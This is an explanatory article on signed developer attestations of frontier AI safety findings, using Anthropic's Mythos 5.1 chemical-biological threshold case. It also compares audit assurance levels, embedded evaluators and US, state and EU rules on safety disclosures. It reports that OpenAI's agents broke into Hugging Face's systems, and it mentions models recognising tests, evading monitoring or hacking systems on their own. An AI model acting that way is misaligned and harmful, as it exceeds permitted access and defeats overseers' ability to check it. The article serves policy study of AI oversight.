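# Developer attestation of AI safety claims before independent audits exist

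## What is a developer attestation?

A developer attestation is a signed statement in which a company that builds AI models vouches for its own safety findings. A named person declares that the company's reported results are true, or that its conclusions from them are well founded. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, run most of the safety tests on their own products and publish the results themselves. Attestation is one proposal for governing frontier AI until outside auditors can routinely check that work.

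A case from 2026 shows what a signed attestation would cover. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested how much the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon and judged the results against two thresholds of its own. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In the system card, the document that accompanied the model, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, and it deployed a companion model, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards carried over from an earlier release.

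When a company publishes a finding of this kind with no outside check, the public has only the company's word and whatever evidence it chose to print. Suppose the law required a named officer, perhaps the chief executive or the head of safety, to sign a statement that she believes the model falls short of CB-2 and has made reasonable inquiry into the grounds for that belief. This requirement would not by itself change the evidence or make the model safer, but it would give her a reason to ask, before signing, how long the testers worked, whether they tested the version that will ship, who inside the company disagreed, and how much doubt lies behind the words "some uncertainty". If the finding turned out to be wrong, an investigator could ask her what she knew and what she did to find out.

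Many companies would first have to decide who that officer is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail.

### The documents behind the signature

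The officer would be signing for work that includes *safety evaluations*. These are tests of what a model can do, or tends to do, that a developer runs to judge whether the model could cause serious harm. Some are automated question sets, and others are red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get the model to give dangerous help.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. CB-1 and CB-2 are examples. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its equivalents Critical Capability Levels. The company says it sets them by tracing the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then identifying the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

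Thresholds are part of a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. How bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic depends on the definition used. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (bill, July 2026) would require death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including help, beyond what is publicly available, with a biological weapon.

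The framework covers every model, while a *transparency report* is published with a new model and gives the risk assessments and results for that model. A system card often serves as the transparency report. These reports vary a good deal in what they include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several and found that all of them were weak on examples of the test material and on detailed lists of elicitation conditions. *Elicitation* is the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability, through prompting, tools or further training. Readers, and the officer who signs the attestation, can make little of a low score unless they know how hard the testers tried.

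### The missing checker

Accountants use the word *assurance* for the confidence that an independent check gives to the users of a statement. In *Three-party relationship*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), an assurance engagement typically involves a responsible party, who answers for the matter being checked; a practitioner, who gathers evidence about it and reports; and the users, whom it affects. The practitioner must be independent. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, the practitioner cannot also be the responsible party, the party that commissions the work or an intended user.

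In the Mythos case, the responsible party is Anthropic. The users include customers, regulators and, in principle, anyone a biological weapon could harm, most of whom will never read a system card. An attestation strengthens the developer's statement and delivers it directly to the people who rely on it, without a practitioner to check it independently.

Anthropic's testing of its own model is less unusual than it may seem. Companies routinely measure their own performance and then have a practitioner examine the measurement. The standard's example is a business that reports on its own sustainability practices. Even then, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, whoever did the measuring ordinarily gives the practitioner a written representation about the information. A developer attestation is close to being that written representation without the examination that would normally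 go with it.

A developer attestation gives no assurance in the accountants' sense, at either of the two standard levels. A practitioner who gives *reasonable* assurance has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion. For *limited* assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came up to suggest a material misstatement. The phrase "reasonable grounds", which matters a great deal for attestation, means something different from reasonable assurance. A signer has reasonable grounds if she believes the statement and has made enough inquiry for a careful person in her position to believe it. This is a test of her conduct, and she can pass it even if nobody outside the company has examined anything.

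The word "attestation" can mislead readers from accounting, where it refers to work the auditor does. CAMICO, which insures accounting firms, defines an attestation engagement as an examination, a review or a set of agreed procedures that concerns a subject for which another party is responsible. Engineers and standards bodies use the term more broadly. Electropedia's *first-party attestation* covers a statement by the person or organisation that provides the object, which is the sense that fits an AI developer. The same entry discourages the label "self-certification" because readers might take it for the work of a certification body.

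The standards bodies' definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020, presupposes specified requirements that someone has shown to be fulfilled. Accountants call such agreed rules *criteria*. The nearest thing to a criterion for Mythos 5.1 was a threshold that Anthropic had drafted. The definition also carries a note that an attestation does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee, so an officer who signs carelessly faces a penalty only if a statute or contract provides one.

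### What an attestation is not

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an *independent audit* in this field as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An *outside evaluation* is narrower. An external team tests the model and reports what it found, but it need not examine the developer's own records or reach a signed conclusion on the developer's claims.

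*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a *safety case* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument is convincing. An officer could sign a safety case, but she could also sign a one-line conclusion with no argument attached.

A *licence* is permission to release a system. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), treats licensing as certification required before release, and certification requires an independent body to find that the system meets set criteria. A developer that only has to attest can release its system on the day it signs the attestation.

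### Four kinds of claim

The finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 depends on other statements and supports a statement about whether to release the model. These statements differ in how an officer could come to know them.

A *procedural claim* concerns what the developer tested and how. In the opening case, the claim is that before release Anthropic ran several evaluations, some by people and some automated, to see whether the model could replace the specialised expertise needed to make a novel weapon. Dates, logs and contracts can show whether such a claim is true, so an officer who signs a false one has either lied or failed to check.

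A *result claim* is about what the test found. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, the most important results came from red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Records help here too, but less than they would with a multiple-choice test, because someone had to decide what counts as good strategic judgement, and another expert might have graded the same transcript differently.

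A *capability claim*, such as "short of CB-2", concerns what the model can or cannot do. This one goes beyond the test results. The testers did not get expert-level help from the model, and Anthropic inferred that a well-resourced team would not get it either. How reliable that inference is depends on how hard the testers tried and how closely the tests resembled the real task. MCNAIR points out that most of the determination depends on the red-teamers' failure to get that help. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of, an RNA design task, had first appeared in May 2026 in the system card for a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

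A *risk claim* concerns whether the remaining danger is acceptable. When Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 behind existing biological safeguards, it implied that release was justified given the model's capabilities and the obstacles to misuse. Developers sometimes state such claims explicitly, as Anthropic did when it assessed the overall alignment risk of another model, Claude Opus 5 (the danger from the model's own misdirected behaviour), as "very low". Google DeepMind (2025) lists analysing a model's capabilities and explicitly determining that a risk is acceptable as distinct parts of its assessment process. They are distinct because judging what is acceptable involves values. Under the US House of Representatives bill, mitigation would be adequate if it ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two honest officers with the same test results could disagree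 about whether a model met that standard.

One of these claims can be true while the next is false. Every test may have run as described, and every score may be accurate, but the model may still be able to do something the testers failed to make it do. Conversely, a model past CB-2 might pose an acceptable risk if only a few vetted laboratories could use it. A law that only told an officer to "attest to safety" would let her choose which of these claims to make, and she would probably choose the procedural one.

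### Whether an interim signature is worth having

The case for attestation is that developers will release models whether or not auditors are available. Qualified outsiders are scarce enough that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it, excuses developers that cannot find independent evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 already relies on companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify it. If the public must rely on a company's account anyway, it seems better to require someone at the company to investigate that account and answer for it.

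Commercial pressure strengthens the case for attestation. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which a company chasing speed and market position also employs the people who judge whether its models are too risky to release, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. A senior officer who signs in her own name has a reason to resist that pressure and to read the safety team's memo. The signed statement also records what the company claimed on a given date, which an auditor or a court could use later.

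The obvious objection to this is that the company is still "checking their own homework", a phrase Brundage and colleagues use. The officer works inside the same firm and under the same incentives, and her signature adds no evidence about the model. It may still add credibility, because a signed declaration looks much like the documents people have learned to trust because an auditor stood behind them. Buhl and colleagues report a similar criticism of safety cases, that they create a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. A signature alone gives critics much less to examine than a safety case, which at least sets out its reasoning.

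Liability could also make the statements worse, because an officer who fears a penalty may make only procedural claims, or hedge a capability claim until it can't be proven false. Supporters can reply that a statute could prescribe both the wording of the statement and the inquiry behind it, but the statute would then need criteria for a good test, the same criteria an auditor would need.

It is unclear whether attestation would reduce or increase demand for audits. A legislature that already has signed attestations may feel less urgency about paying for anything better. But the officers who have to sign may seek audits themselves, since an independent opinion is about the strongest protection they could buy.

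## Why can independent audits not do this job yet?

An officer at an AI developer who wanted an independent opinion before signing a safety statement would struggle to get one in late 2026. A few small organisations could test the model for some weeks and report their findings, if they had staff available, but they could not examine the developer as an accounting firm examines a client's books. The field has few qualified people and no agreed rules for judging a developer, and the developer decides what an outsider may see. Developers have promised to give outsiders more access, but the promises are voluntary, and the first state laws on AI auditors deal mainly with who may act as one.

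### What an audit could establish

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level depends on how long the auditors work, how much non-public material they see and how much they have to rely on the company's own statements. At the lowest level, auditors mostly query the model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What she could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
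|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Tests in the time allowed produced no evidence of a given dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that departs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, plus logs, incident records and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas she did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
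| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | The company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen | Perhaps late 2027 |

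Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. One of their first examples is from 2025, when METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. They concede that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

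An AAL-1 audit would add least to the most doubtful part of the finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, which is Anthropic's inference about a well-resourced team. The auditors could run their own biology tests with the safety filters switched off and report that three weeks of work had produced no expert-level help. But an AAL-1 audit can miss abilities that take skill to elicit, so this result would leave the inference largely untested.

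An AAL-1 auditor also relies heavily on the company's own representations. If an officer makes a careless one, the audit can repeat her error. A duty to make reasonable inquiry would still be useful once AAL-1 audits are routine. It would matter less at AAL-2, where auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one on sale, and base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves.

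### No agreed rules to audit against

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough to use. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and prohibits payment that depends on the results. These rules make an evaluator easier to trust, but they don't define how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

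Part of the difficulty is scientific. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. That judgement is old for this field, but researchers were making similar complaints in the autumn of 2026. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it was very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex, because each step from a single model to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation.

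The FRONTIER Act, the US House of Representatives bill of July 2026, would have assessors propose the missing criteria themselves. An organisation applying for a licence as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that assesses AI developers, would submit its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate. This would let methods change as models do, but two licensed IVOs could also measure the same developer differently and disagree without either making a mistake.

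An auditor does have a standard to check against when assessing only whether a developer followed its own frontier AI framework. The bill would require such an audit, separate from the IVO's assessment. It can test procedural claims well, and result claims to some extent. But an auditor could give the company a clean report without assessing whether the framework's thresholds were in the right place, or whether the tests were good enough to show that a model fell below them.

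### Too few people

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described the evaluators as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. They have also completed little work. METR's *Featured Research* lists six reviews and investigations between late October 2025 and late August 2026, four of them about Anthropic.

Another of the six concerned an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total. There was more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'.

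Later engagements are larger. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, announced that it is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months on one family of risks at one developer. A full audit would need a much wider range of skills. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines in which Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues list expertise from cybersecurity and physical safety to privacy and mental health. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists as subcontractors, but they note that many of the people who know frontier AI best own shares in the companies they would be auditing.

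Developers could easily afford to pay for more auditing. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The House bill defines a "very large" developer partly by spending of at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, so a million-dollar audit would be at most 0.01% of that spending. But some evaluators won't take developers' money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, and it cites this independence as one reason its research can be accurate. It does use large amounts of free model access from developers, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. An evaluator with such a policy has to rely on philanthropy or public money to grow.

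### Access on the developer's terms

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with access before release often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before it came out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. How dangerous it is also depends on the controls around it, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves.

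An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company and can follow a model through training, testing and internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea and promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems that assessors find before the findings are published (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

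In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believed they had been fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. An auditor who can't get candid answers from staff has to depend on documents that the company selects.

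OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

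OpenAI gives outside assessors access to its systems, but limits it. Depending on the task, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, Mother Jones reported, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also redacts confidential information before the assessors publish.

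OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge how far to trust its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The Apollo pilot has the length of an AAL-2 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale and some of the access, but AAL-2 auditors would also interview people across safety, security, policy and product and assess the company's broader practices.

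Embedded evaluations may suit attestation better than their present limits suggest. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising each assessment around a developer's safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or falsify. A signed attestation would give them a dated claim with fixed wording and a person to question about it.

### The White House Accord

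President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control, which the National Law Review sets out:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers and the possibility that a model hacks into systems by itself.
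2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company is fixing the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees the reports from both and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Large companies in other industries use much the same arrangement, but the accord lacks the details that make the arrangement effective there. It leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, which methods to use, what the report should contain and whether anyone outside the company will see it. It creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge.

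Avani Desai, in *Schellman CEO* (2026), points out that two developers could honour the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, which supports her point. OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme satisfies them, though he thinks it breaks Altman's broader promise.

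The executives signed a promise about how their companies would behave. This was not an attestation, because none of them vouched for a particular test result or a conclusion about a particular model.

### When the client chooses and pays

If AI audits became common, developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. Critics expect this to produce lenient audits, because an auditor who upsets a client may not get another contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators already say they are careful because they want developers to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

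Auditors' independence is especially at risk in frontier AI because there are so few clients. Brundage and colleagues report that in other fields, a firm's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An audit firm that served only the six companies that signed the accord, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its fees from each. They suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with plenty of other business.

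One remedy is to stop developers from paying their evaluators directly. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues would make payment from another source a condition of AAL-3. This would help, but it would probably not be enough, because METR takes no payment for its reviews and still depends on developers for access. Evaluators would also need a right of access that the developer could not withdraw after an unwelcome report.

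AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer's risks pays for the mistake out of its own capital, so it has a stronger incentive than an auditor to examine the developer closely, at least for losses of ordinary size. The incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because the damage may exceed the policy limit, which caps the insurer's loss, and because there is little claims history for setting prices. Insurers also appear wary of covering AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about whether policies may exclude them.

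Other proposals would still have the developer pay for audits but try to limit its influence over them. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to admit several evaluation groups on equal terms and leave them full editorial control. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. OpenAI's November protocols already include conflict disclosures and waiting periods of this kind. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer and its compliance auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, though the developer could still pay for the audit.

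### Consequences for a careless auditor

An auditor's opinion is worth more when the auditor loses something by getting it wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend an oversight body for AI auditors that could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. But when they wrote in January 2026, the field had no accreditation programme, so auditors could not be penalised in this way.

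Under the House bill, the Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence from the industry, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This would give an IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing. But if tests are as unreliable as Mallen and Reuel describe, even a careful IVO could lose its licence over a weakness it missed, which could discourage small organisations from applying.

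Damages are a less promising sanction, since a small nonprofit could not pay for a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, without leaving a gap in which nobody is liable. They also cite research on financial auditing which found that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved the results. This gives some support for personal signatures in general, but the research concerns outside professionals applying settled standards. An AI company's officer would be judging her own employer's work without such standards.

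### When audits become compulsory

Legislators have started to build a market for auditors, but the measures differ in whether anyone has to use it.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it provides | When a developer must have an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | House bill, July 2026 | A yearly outside audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later |
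| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Same bill | A licensed IVO judges whether a very large developer's risk management is adequate | Only once licensed IVOs exist; licensing rules are due within 180 days of enactment |
| California's two auditor laws | Signed in autumn 2026 | Standards for IVOs and a registry of evaluators | Undecided for embedded evaluators; an expert group was due to advise in November |
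| Connecticut's IVO pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | The state may approve up to five IVOs | No general duty; certification helps a company in court |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | An external auditor or evaluator for each company | Voluntary |

California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. In August, AI Frontiers described the bill as having failed for the session. Governor Gavin Newsom nevertheless signed a law on standards for IVOs, together with the one creating the registry. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and whether to define an adequate audit. In the same month, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concluded that California would need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

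People who want better audits disagree about how much legal requirements would help. Bauer-Kahan believes that strong requirements can stop developers from testing for show. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right, because a legal duty ensures that an audit takes place, but the audit's quality still depends on the criteria and access described above.

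Even if Congress voted quickly, there would be a long gap before audits were required. If the FRONTIER Act became law at the start of 2027, an existing large developer would have until the start of 2028 to retain its first compliance auditor. The auditor would then judge the developer against a framework the developer had written, subject to federal minimum requirements.

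## What must developers already state about safety, and who signs?

Until audits are compulsory, the public depends on what developers publish about their own models. California's SB 53 has required them to publish some of this information since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Several leading developers have also signed the European Union's code of practice. The FRONTIER Act would add a federal duty if Congress passed it. California's law and the federal bill both prohibit some false statements about safety, but a false statement made honestly but carelessly would breach only California's. Neither requires anyone at the company to sign what it publishes.

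### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or have begun a training run of that size. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes a stricter tier for "large" developers, whose gross revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its frontier AI framework.

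The required statements are mainly procedural and result claims. A large developer's framework must describe how it sets capability thresholds and how it weighs assessments before deploying a model, so its report may well include a capability claim such as "short of CB-2". But the developer chooses the threshold, the tests and the wording. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing that September, calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer that did little testing can still comply by summarising it.

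Most of this goes to the public, but one part is confidential. When a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk of using its own models internally, it sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside readers may learn nothing about the period before release, when only the developer's staff are using a model.

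SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The committee's description does not limit the ban to published reports, so a misleading claim in a chief executive's blog post could breach it.

The ban does not require proof that the developer knew the statement was false. The developer's state of mind matters only to the exemption, which covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company reports that its model fell short of a biological threshold and sincerely believes it, but nobody checked whether the testers had used the version about to ship. If the finding is false, sincerity alone would not qualify the statement for the exemption.

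The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote applies only to large ones.

### How the California rule became milder

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and the Assembly committee described it as much narrower than SB 1047.

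Opponents then won further changes. According to the committee, amendments of 5 September 2025 added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosures. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

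The exemption is easy to defend. Without it, a developer that tested a model carefully and honestly reported its conclusion would have broken the law if later research proved the conclusion wrong. Losing the audits as well is harder to defend, because whether a statement was reasonable depends on what the developer did to check it, and the audits might have given the state some evidence of that.

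### New York and the European Union

Kodama and Chen do not discuss New York's RAISE Act separately because it closely resembles California's SB 53. The main differences they identify are that New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, and that New York requires more detailed frontier AI frameworks. More detailed frameworks give outsiders more specific promises to compare with a developer's conduct. The two laws may still treat careless false statements differently, because that can depend on a single word in a clause, as the federal bill shows.

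The EU's code of practice elaborates on the AI Act, the Union's main AI law. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Like the White House Accord, the code contains promises about future conduct and is not an attestation.

A developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must still comply with the AI Act and show by other adequate means that it does. Under the EU guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, it is expected to explain its measures, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. The Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

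Signatories must also report serious incidents to the European AI Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten for a death. They must update the office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. Claims about incidents are easier to check than claims about capabilities, because they concern past events that have usually left records.

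The code gives more guidance than SB 53 on the testing behind a safety statement. It calls for evaluators to have enough access, documentation, computing power and staff, and it recommends at least twenty business days with a model before release. If a risk assessment requires it, evaluators may also get access to the model's internal workings and to versions with minimal safeguards. An officer who had to sign for a test result could use these provisions as a checklist. If the evaluators had five days with a heavily filtered version, she would have good reason to question a reassuring result.

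Both the code and SB 53 already use something close to a reasonable-grounds standard, but they apply it to employees who report problems. Signatories to the code promise not to retaliate against a worker who gives the authorities information that she has "reasonable grounds" to believe. California protects staff who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their employer has broken SB 53, and Kodama and Chen give a false statement about catastrophic risk as an example of a violation. An engineer who reports that her company has overstated a safety result is therefore protected even if she is wrong, as long as she had good reason to believe it.

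### The FRONTIER Act's transparency report

Section 4(d) of the US House of Representatives bill would require a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. California already requires much of the same content: the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and each assessment of catastrophic risk, with its results and the extent of outside involvement. A developer deploying a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone publication but would still have to send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create.

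The federal bill defines a large developer differently from California. It would count a company as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore qualify as a large developer under the bill but not under California's rules.

The federal duty to report risk assessments nominally also covers smaller developers. But it applies only to assessments a developer conducted under its frontier AI framework, and the bill requires only large developers to have such a framework. A smaller developer without one could leave that part of its report empty.

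Under the federal bill, developers could redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They would have to describe and justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so an official could compare the two versions and judge whether the omissions had created a false impression. California also allows redactions, but the developer only has to keep the withheld material for five years.

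The bill's rules on false statements vary from document to document, as the comparison with SB 53 shows.

| Statement | To whom | Who signs | When a false statement is unlawful | What excuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: statements about catastrophic risk, including those in transparency reports | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | No named signer | When it is materially false or misleading; no proof of knowledge needed | Good faith and reasonableness together |
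| FRONTIER Act: transparency report | The public; the Under Secretary first if the deployment is confidential | No named signer | When the developer knowingly makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression | Good faith and reasonableness together |
| FRONTIER Act: registration statement | The Under Secretary | No named signer; the developer lists three contacts | When it contains false information; no mention of knowledge | No stated excuse |
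| FRONTIER Act: developer's response to an IVO's assessment | The Under Secretary | No developer officer; the IVO signs an opinion that goes with it | When it contains a material misrepresentation or omission; no mention of knowledge | No stated excuse |
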